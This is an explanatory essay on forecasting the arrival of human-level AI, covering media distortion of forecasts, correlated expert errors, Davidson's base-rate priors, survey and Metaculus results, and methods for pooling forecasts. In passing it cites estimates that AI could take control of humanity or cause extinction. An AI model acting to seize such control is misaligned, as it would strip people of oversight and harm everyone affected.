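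Journalists have many forecasts to choose from and tend to quote the most striking, which can greatly distort the picture. As an invented example, suppose that 20 equally well-informed researchers have median forecasts scattered around 10 years, with half of them between 6 and 16 (a σ of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale). The earliest of the 20 will typically be a little under 3 years and the latest about 37. A newspaper that quotes the earliest will report "within three years", and a television debate between the two extremes will suggest that nobody knows, though most of the 20 roughly agree.

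The same thing happens within one person's range. Amar Ujala's article gives Hinton's estimate as three to ten years, but its headline mentions only three years.

Reporters also misread revisions. Early in 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and others reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI. AI Futures Project objected that the articles compared his old most likely year, 2027, with newer figures of a different kind, such as medians, and treated a default setting based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. His team contributed to the confusion by keeping 2027 as the scenario's date after his median moved to 2028, because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing the story would have been a nuisance.

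A forecast's most likely date and its median can be far apart. If "5 to 20 years" is read as a 50% interval, the median is mid-2033, but the most likely date is the end of 2026. A reporter who printed the most likely date in 2023 and the median a year later would report a delay of more than six years, although the forecast had not changed.

### Ten experts who share a source

When several eminent researchers give similar dates, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, because these forecasters learn from one another. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within five years. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. The Redwood Research analyst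 thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra for their help. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland.

Forecasts made by different methods can rely on the same data. Lifland and his co-authors list several simple calculations that put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of them start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic published about itself, so errors in those would move most of the dates together.

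The statisticians Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the cost of such sharing in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means that one expert's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 means that they always make the same error. If each expert's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

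m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As the number of experts grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.5 no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
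| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A listener therefore learns more from a few experts in different circles than from many in the same circle. If the correlation between experts is 0.8 within a circle and 0.2 between circles, one expert from each of two circles provides as much information as 1.7 independent experts, while ten from the same circle provide only as much as 1.2. After hearing Hinton, a listener would learn more from an economist who studies how industries adopt technology than from nine more researchers who signed the same letter.

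Nobody knows ρ for AI timelines. In principle, one can estimate it from past forecasts by comparing how far experts differ from one another with how far they miss the actual outcome. If their dates typically differ from the group's average by 5 years but miss the true date by 7, ρ is about 1 − 5²/7², or 0.49. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of human-level AI, so the estimate has to come from forecasts on smaller questions.

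Those questions suggest a high figure. If each of the 1,000 researchers who answered the question about mathematics had typically been off by 30 years, independently of the others, their median should have missed by only a year or so, but it seems to have missed by 28. Todd also found that experts, superforecasters and the public nearly all expected slower progress on the same tests than actually occurred.

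But all of these misses may come from a single surprise, the speed of progress after 2024. Three independent groups would err in the same direction on any one question a quarter of the time by chance, so we can't tell from one surprise whether ρ is 0.3 or 0.9. The correlation may also be lower for dates decades away, where forecasters rely more on their own assumptions and less on the latest test scores. A ρ between 0.5 and 0.8 seems reasonable for researchers who work on the same methods and follow the same news, with a lower value for people from different fields.

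In the spring and summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio both gave a range of 5 to 20 years. They had worked on the same technology for decades, had seen the same new systems and knew each other's views. With a σ of 1.03, one such forecast gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 54 years. If their errors were independent, hearing both would narrow it to about 3 to 33 years. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.8, the interval narrows only to about 2 to 50 years, so Bengio's agreement adds very little to Hinton's forecast.

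## Base rates and group forecasts to set beside the individual

Hinton and Bengio share so much of their evidence that comparing either one's timeline with a forecast made another way is more informative than comparing the two with each other. A base rate is the most independent choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about neural networks. But nobody has built human-level AI, so there are no past cases to count.

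### Counting failures since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, avoids this problem by counting failed attempts. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI began as a field, and has heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded. Success means AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

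Davidson starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if we had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. If each year of AI research is a trial, 70 years of failure give next year a 1 in 72 chance of success. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, absurdly high for such an ambitious project. Counting each month as a trial would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the research would have been the same.

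Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/N. In the simplest version of his formula, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1 / (N + n). For a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the 70 years from 1957 to 2026, that is 1/370. The chance of failing in all of the next four years is then

369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372 × 372/373 = 369/373

so the chance of success by the end of 2030 is 4/373, or about 1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 it is 4/173, or about 2%.

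| First-trial probability | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6% |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5.3% | 12% | 24% |

The first-trial probability has to come from a reference class, a set of things similar enough to AGI to learn from. Davidson considered technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 hard to justify. The choice is still a judgement, because someone who thinks of the Moon landings will pick a higher figure than someone who thinks of fusion power, which physicists have pursued for about as long as AI.

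The 70 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Most of the pessimism comes from the starting assumption, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a wait of about 300 years for an even chance of success. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. A base rate of 1% quoted against Hinton's timeline therefore mostly reflects a guess about how hard the problem looked in 1956.

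### Years, researchers or computing power

Davidson counted trials in years, and also in percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers and in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
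| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The later start assumes that serious attempts could begin only when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable. The other two definitions give higher figures because research and computing have been growing quickly, so each year contains more trials. As an invented example, if the past 70 years had contained 70 trials and the next four contained eight, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give 8/377, or about 2%, for those four years, twice the figure for annual trials.

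Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and a 20% chance by 2100. The estimate includes an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and he says he set the weights by intuition. New evidence should therefore shift this 8% far more easily than it would shift the 8% chance of drawing a particular card from a pack of known size.

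His central projection assumed that spending on computing would rise to $1 billion by 2036, but AI companies passed that figure for a single model about a decade early. Faster spending means more trials in the near future, but also that more trials have already failed.

### What the base rate leaves out

The calculation ignores how close AI is to human ability and how fast it is improving. Davidson lists this as a weakness, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. The annual version counts every year without AGI as an equal failure, so a year in which AI settled open questions in mathematics counts the same as 1974. The years 2023 to 2026 therefore lowered the next year's chance from 1/366 to 1/370.

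Davidson's assumption that each trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, as he admits. He tested it against models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two kinds of model agreed within a factor of two, so this flaw matters less than the missing evidence about progress.

A listener can add the evidence of recent years' progress by multiplying odds. A 2.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is odds of 4 to 169, and the 28% chance given by the loose reading of "5 to 20 years" is odds of 28 to 72. To move from 2.3% to 28%, that progress must be about 16 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it is not. Starting from 1.1%, it must be 36 times as likely.

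People with early dates and people with late ones disagree mainly about whether recent progress is such strong evidence. Someone who thinks systems like today's would hardly ever appear decades before AGI can accept a factor of 16. Ege Erdil doubts that test scores measure progress towards AGI, and someone who shares that doubt might accept only a factor of 3, which raises 2.3% to about 7%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

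The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters and the public. Its AGI question, which panellists answered in April and May 2026, requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same results gives a different threshold, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

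The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. This is a typical panellist's probability, not the share of experts who expect AGI this century. The institute then asked when it would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

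Quoting "2050" without the 80% makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. A lognormal curve drawn through the same dates gives 2 to 3% by the end of 2030, close to the base rate with a first-trial probability of 1/100.

A median also doesn't show how much the panellists disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts. So even if Hinton expects AI to surpass people decades earlier than the median expert does, some of the experts probably agree with him.

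The panel's other answers suggest that its AGI date is too late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but AI will do so in early 2027 if the time horizons METR measures keep growing at their long-run pace.

The experts also think AI could have large effects without AGI. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of agriculture or greater, well above the 20% that their answers imply for AGI by 2039. The higher figure may be more relevant to someone worried about harm to a whole society.

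### A disputed question about rapid progress

Critics said the institute misreported a question from the panel's first report, in November 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

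*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, uses an example to show why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid, and 20% of the time if it were slower. Her chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The share of panellists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity, a proportion of people rather than a probability. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the wrong question.

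The institute corrected its wording. It defended the question by arguing that people will disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so researchers can score the forecasts. It also said that its main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a question that can be scored.

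A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher by 2030. The panel had no slower option, which may have led panellists to treat fast progress as normal.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the problem by asking for a probability, but panellists still had to predict their colleagues' verdict as well as the technology. For probabilities near 80%, this makes little difference. An expert who gives AGI an 85% chance, and trusts the panel to judge correctly nine times in ten, should answer 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 78%. The effect on the date may be larger, since a majority probably won't agree that AGI exists until some time after a company has built it.

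### The survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest large survey of AI researchers. Its 2,778 respondents had published in leading journals or conference proceedings. They answered in October 2023, so their forecasts don't account for systems released since.

The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116. The wording seems to have affected the answers, perhaps because "occupation" makes people think of a whole job, with its responsibilities and exceptions, while "task" suggests something a machine can finish. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the occupations question also requiring economic deployment,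 but that cannot be the reason, because the survey told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Asking about tasks or occupations also changes the forecasts for near dates. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. If neither has happened by the end of 2026, lognormal curves through these dates and the medians give a 13% chance for tasks and a 3% chance for occupations by the end of 2030. Someone could quote either figure as "what AI researchers think".

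The dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same event in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 survey is good evidence that many researchers took human-level AI seriously, but weak evidence about whether it will come in 2035 or 2050.

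### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that scores anyone's forecasts on public questions. In mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. To count, a system must pass a set of tests that includes a long conversation with human judges and the robotic assembly of a model car. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and no robotics, had a median of September 2027.

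These medians have moved a good deal. In 2023 the median for the weaker system was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That date passed without a system meeting the tests. Earlier in 2026 the median was June 2028, and by the middle of the year it had moved ten months earlier. All these figures predate METR's November estimate, which led several other forecasters to choose earlier dates.

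The answers also do not fit together well. Forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. That would put it in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians need not add up, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of any single date from the site.

Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Nobody who predicts extinction can get credit for being right, so the usual reason for trusting a scored forecast doesn't apply. The figure also covers only extinction, whereas Hinton's 10 to 20% is his estimate of the chance that AI takes control.

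### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses a model built from measurements of AI's effect on software work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple version with three inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20 times. The extra speed is the speed-up minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the "automated coder" around May 2028.

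The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up engineers today. If the speed-up were only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The higher estimates rest partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, whose average answer in April was a fourfold speed-up. The modellers think such staff probably exaggerate.

In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for that AI was February 2027. They also cite a newer calculation by Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can speed up its own software research without more hardware. The difference between that and his earlier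 base rate of 8% by 2036 comes largely from evidence that the base rate set aside.

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Someone who thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and would rule out such AI before 2028, should lower the 35 to 65% range to about 25 to 45%. The model also failed to predict METR's November estimate, which is another reason for caution.

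Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reads the same news less dramatically. He agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Different events, different dates

Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a timeline: the time until an AI has certain abilities, until it changes the physical world, until it runs AI research without people, until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Forecasts that use the same term can also refer to different events. In the survey of AI authors, "high-level machine intelligence" means AI that is better than people at every task. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, where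 the median date was 2030, it means AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The organisers found many of that group's members through one newsletter and the social network X, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The next table compares the forecasts. The last column roughly converts them to a common date, assuming that the event has not happened by the end of 2026.

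| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's method, annual trials | AI does virtually any mental task as well as any human, as cheaply | Centuries away | 1–2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) | 2–3% |
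| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines could do every job, including physical ones | 2116 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines could do every task, including physical ones | 2047 | 13% |
| Hinton in 2023, loose reading | AI overtakes human intelligence, not further defined | 2035 | 28% |
| Metaculus | One system passes a list of tests, including robotics | November 2030 | Just over 50% |
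| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Over 50% |

Any AI that met the panel's definition would almost certainly also meet Legg's, since "minimal AGI" need only match an ordinary person. The panel's 2 to 3% by 2030 is therefore a lower limit on the chance of Legg's event, and it is consistent with both his long-standing 50% for 2028 and the provisional 65% he gave in November 2026.

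Another way is to use the gap between an easier and a harder event that the same group has dated. Metaculus forecasters expect the general system three years and two months after the weakly general one. If Hinton's "smarter than people" is an easy event like the weakly general system, and the listener cares about a hard one like the general system, delaying his whole distribution by that gap cuts the chance by the end of 2030 from 28% to about 6%. If his event lies halfway between the two, the chance is 18%. Much of the apparent disagreement between Hinton and the expert panel could therefore exist because they forecast different events.

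The gap between these milestones is also uncertain. Metaculus puts it at years, but Lifland and colleagues would put it at months, because they expect AI that can do its own research to speed up everything that follows. A gap of months would leave Hinton's 28% almost unchanged, so any comparison with the panel has to use a range of about 6 to 28%.

A listener should not compare forecasts of two different events when no forecaster has dated both, because the gap between the events is then unknown. Christiano's three-year warning of an AI takeover, for example, should not be set against the panel's 2050 date for AI that can do every office job. A takeover might need far less than that ability, or might never follow from it. The panel's questions about harm are a better match. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters answer many of these questions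 assuming a particular pace of AI progress, which helps to separate how likely harm is from how soon the technology comes.

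## Combining the forecasts, with a worked example

On a loose reading, Hinton's 2023 forecast gives AI a 28% chance of surpassing people by the end of 2030. The base rate gives 1 to 2%, and the group forecasts range from 2% to more than 50%. Planners need a single probability for each date. The usual methods of combining forecasts give nearly the same answer when forecasters agree, but very different ones when one expects AI soon and another expects it decades later.

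### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If the forecasters give an event the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the combined probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The same formula works for a whole timeline if it is applied to each year separately. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), central banks and private forecasters increasingly combine several models to produce their published probabilities, and the linear pool, which dates from 1961, is a standard way to do this.

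The method suits a listener who does not know which expert to trust. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives the example of one expert who puts the chance of an event at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. If each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%.

A linear pool also shows how far the experts disagree, because their disagreement makes the combined forecast wider. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the formula for two equally weighted forecasters with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

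variance of the pool = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4

Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2032 and another in 2052, each with a standard deviation of three years. The first term, the average of their variances, is 9. The second, their disagreement, is 20² / 4, or 100. The pool's standard deviation is the square root of 109, or 10.4 years, more than three times either forecaster's. Its 90% interval runs from 2028 to 2056.

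### Averaging the log odds

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. For a single event, the formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

With equal weights, this means multiplying two experts' odds and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 9 (10%) and 1 to 99 (1%) give 1 to 29.8, or 3.2%, compared with 5.5% from the linear pool.

If every expert agrees that a new piece of evidence doubles the odds, this method gives the same result whether the experts update before the listener pools their forecasts or the listener pools first and then updates. The linear pool can give different results. Two experts at 10% and 28% who double their odds move to 18% and 44%, which average 31%, while doubling the odds of their original 19% average gives 32%.

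Averaging log odds also makes better use of an expert who has good reason to be confident. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider learns something and lowers their estimate to 1 in 10,000, the average of the two probabilities stays at about 5%, but the forecast from averaging log odds falls from 1% to 0.3%.

The drawback of the logarithmic pool is that one very confident expert can nearly cancel another's warning. If one engineer puts the chance of a dam failing this winter at 10% and a second puts it at one in a billion, the pool gives about 1 in 95,000. Few people living below the dam would accept that figure, because the chance that the second engineer has made a mistake is far higher than 1 in 95,000. The linear pool gives 5%.

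Which average to use depends on why the experts disagree. The linear pool suits forecasts that rest on rival assumptions, only one of which can be right. Averaging log odds is better when the experts have all considered the same possibilities but each holds a different part of the evidence. Hinton and LeCun disagree mostly about assumptions, such as whether today's methods lack something essential, which favours the linear pool for AI timelines. On questions with less at stake, the choice makes little difference. Across about 850 settled Metaculus questions, averaging log odds scored slightly better than averaging probabilities (Brier scores of 0.116 and 0.122), but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than the choice of average.

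### Averaging the dates

Many people would combine 2032 and 2052 by saying 2042. Quantile averaging extends this to whole distributions by averaging the forecasters' 5% dates, their medians and their 95% dates. With Q₁(r) as the date by which the first forecaster gives the event a probability r, the formula is

Q(r) = w₁Q₁(r) + w₂Q₂(r) + …

The table applies the methods to the two forecasters who expect 2032 and 2052.

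| Method | Median | 90% interval | Chance of arrival between 2037 and 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2042 | 2028 to 2056 | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2042 | 2037 to 2047 | 90% |
| Quantile average | 2042 | 2037 to 2047 | 90% |

The quantile average puts 90% probability on a period to which each forecaster gives only 5%. The logarithmic pool of the two full curves does the same, because it gives more weight to dates that neither forecaster rules out. Only the linear pool's interval contains both forecasters' predicted dates.

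Quantile averaging has serious defenders. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that it always gives the same mean as the linear pool with a lower variance, and tested both methods on forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. The lower variance is an improvement if the linear pool was too wide.

On the Delft panels, however, the quantile average was usually too narrow. Cooke compared the methods on 49 of these panels, and a standard calibration test rejected the quantile average at the 5% level on 28 of them, compared with two for the equally weighted linear pool. Averaging medians also gave worse central estimates, with a typical error of 63% of the true value, against 43% for the linear pool. This is partly because one expert who is very wrong can shift an average of medians a long way.

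Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolating between forecasts of two different things. If experts have described their uncertainty about a pollutant 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible forecast for 15 kilometres. Hinton doesn't define "smarter than people", so his forecast may call for the same kind of interpolation. If the event he means lies halfway between the weakly general and general AI systems in Metaculus's forecasts, averaging the medians of those forecasts gives about April 2029.

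### Treating the statement as evidence

A Bayesian listener does not average at all. The listener asks how likely the researcher was to make such a statement if the event is coming, and how likely if it is not, and multiplies the odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the event is coming / chance of the statement if it is not)

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that dangerous AI arrives by 2030, and thinks researchers like Hinton would forecast early dates in 60% of cases where it does and 40% of cases where it does not. Hearing an early forecast then multiplies the listener's odds by 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, which is a probability of about 14%. If a researcher would have said "5 to 20 years" either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%.

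This method handles shared sources well. If the listener then hears Bengio give the same range, the ratio for his statement must take Hinton's into account. If Bengio was 95% likely to agree with Hinton when AI is coming by 2030 and 90% likely when it is not, the ratio is 1.06 and the estimate rises only to 15%. Multiplying by 1.5 again, as if the two statements were independent, would give 20%.

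The weakness is that nobody knows the error rates. Weather services can count how often forecasters predicted rain on dry days, but nobody has counted how often pioneers predicted human-level AI when it was not coming. Simon and Minsky made such predictions in the 1960s, which shows that the second percentage is well above zero, but two people from one generation are too few to estimate it accurately.

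### Pushing the average further out

Extremizing means moving a combined probability further from its starting point, usually 50%. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each then forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. That average is right if they saw the same evidence. If they saw different evidence, whoever combines the forecasts should multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

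The general formula raises the change in the odds to a power a:

new odds = starting odds × (pooled odds / starting odds)ᵃ

For the two experts, a is 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is identical. In the simplest statistical model, where their errors follow bell curves of equal width, the right value of a is the effective number of experts. Two experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.1 independent experts, so their 80% forecast should rise only to 82%. Forecasters of AI read the same test results and talk to one another, so the argument for extremizing their average is weak.

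Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that averaging experts' forecasts can be much better than trusting an expert chosen at random. They also proved that a listener who knows the experts' shared prior can improve on the average by extremizing, which means moving the average away from that prior. The prior need not be 50%.

For AI timelines, the result of extremizing depends heavily on the prior. If the pooled estimate for arrival by the end of 2030 is 15%, extremizing with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 7% when the prior is 50% and raises it to about 33% when the prior is a base rate of 2.3%. Forecasters do not agree on a prior for human-level AI, so a listener can use extremizing to justify almost any change, and it is safer to leave the average alone.

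### What the evidence shows about weights

Cooke's performance weighting method weights each expert by their answers to the test questions given to the Delft panels. The weight is the product of two scores, one for calibration (called statistical accuracy) and one for how narrow the expert's intervals are. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, however famous they are.

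Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better in 32 panels when scored on the same questions that set the weights, but that test favors it. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each panel's test questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000.

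Performance weighting helped mostly by making the forecasts sharper. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy score was only roughly three-quarters as high. The method worked best in panels that included at least one well-calibrated expert.

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. The statistician Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 panels and found a significant advantage, then to 40 and found none.

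Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine one expert who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another who gives it 20%, and a run of tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, so that both experts deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the expert who expected heads gets four times the weight of the other. The weighted forecast for the missing tail is then 32%, instead of the 50% that the full record supports. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so the method always scores worse than it should. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented performance weighting, and other teams' code has given different results for the same panels.

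Without good test questions, equal weights are hard to beat. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) cites many reviews finding that simple averages and medians do as well as or better than more complicated methods. Its opening example is Sung Won Sohn, an economist who was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005 but ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation over the next six months.

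They then measured the same effect on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. Averaging the whole panel gave errors 21% smaller than a typical member's, while following whoever had been most accurate last time gave errors 15% smaller. Averaging a small group of the best recent forecasters did better than either. Three people were enough when ranked on their latest results, and six when ranked on their whole record.

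The same three researchers found a similar pattern in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the ten economists with the best results over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and adding more people made the average worse. A related approach is to weight people by how much they improve the group's forecast. Budescu and Chen tested this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* with 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, and it beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy.

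People tend to undervalue averaging. When Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults how accurate the average of five forecasters would be, 67 gave the average of the five individual errors, as though high and low guesses never cancelled out. In another of their experiments, 40 students chose a single economist over the average of 11 economists 80% of the time. Mannes and colleagues also cite studies in which people who already had an opinion moved, on average, about 30% of the way towards an adviser's, when averaging the two would have meant moving 50%.

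People also dislike disagreement among forecasters, although averaging depends on it. Fuqua describes an experiment in which people who saw only consultants' predictions preferred consultants who agreed with one another. A letter with 400 signatures may persuade for the same reason, even if most of the signatories rely on the same evidence.

All these methods for choosing a smaller group need past results, and AI researchers have none for human-level AI. Testing Hinton, Hassabis and Legg on questions that will have answers within a year would not solve this, because in the 2022 tournament skill at short-term questions was no guide to whose long-term forecast to trust.

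### The calculation

The individual forecast is a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. It comes from treating Hinton's "5 to 20 years" as a 50% interval, or from widening Bengio's 90% interval to correct for overprecision.

The group forecast is 13%, from the 2023 survey of AI authors, for machines that can do every task. The base rate starts at Davidson's 2.3%, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/100. Multiplying it by a cautious factor of 3 for recent progress gives about 7%. The average of 13% and 7% is 10%, which is the listener's estimate before hearing from Hinton.

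The linear pool gives (1 − w) × 10% + w × 28%, where w is the weight on the individual. A weight of 10% gives 9% + 2.8%, or 11.8%, and a weight of 30% gives 7% + 8.4%, or 15.4%.

The individual forecast gives a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives after 2049 or never. A lognormal curve through the survey's answers gives 51%. The base rate gives 88%, or 71% if recent progress triples the odds of arrival by 2049. Averaging the survey's 51% with the adjusted base rate of 71% gives 61%.

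| Weight on the individual | By end of 2030, linear pool | By end of 2030, log odds | After 2049, linear pool | After 2049, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 57% | 57% |
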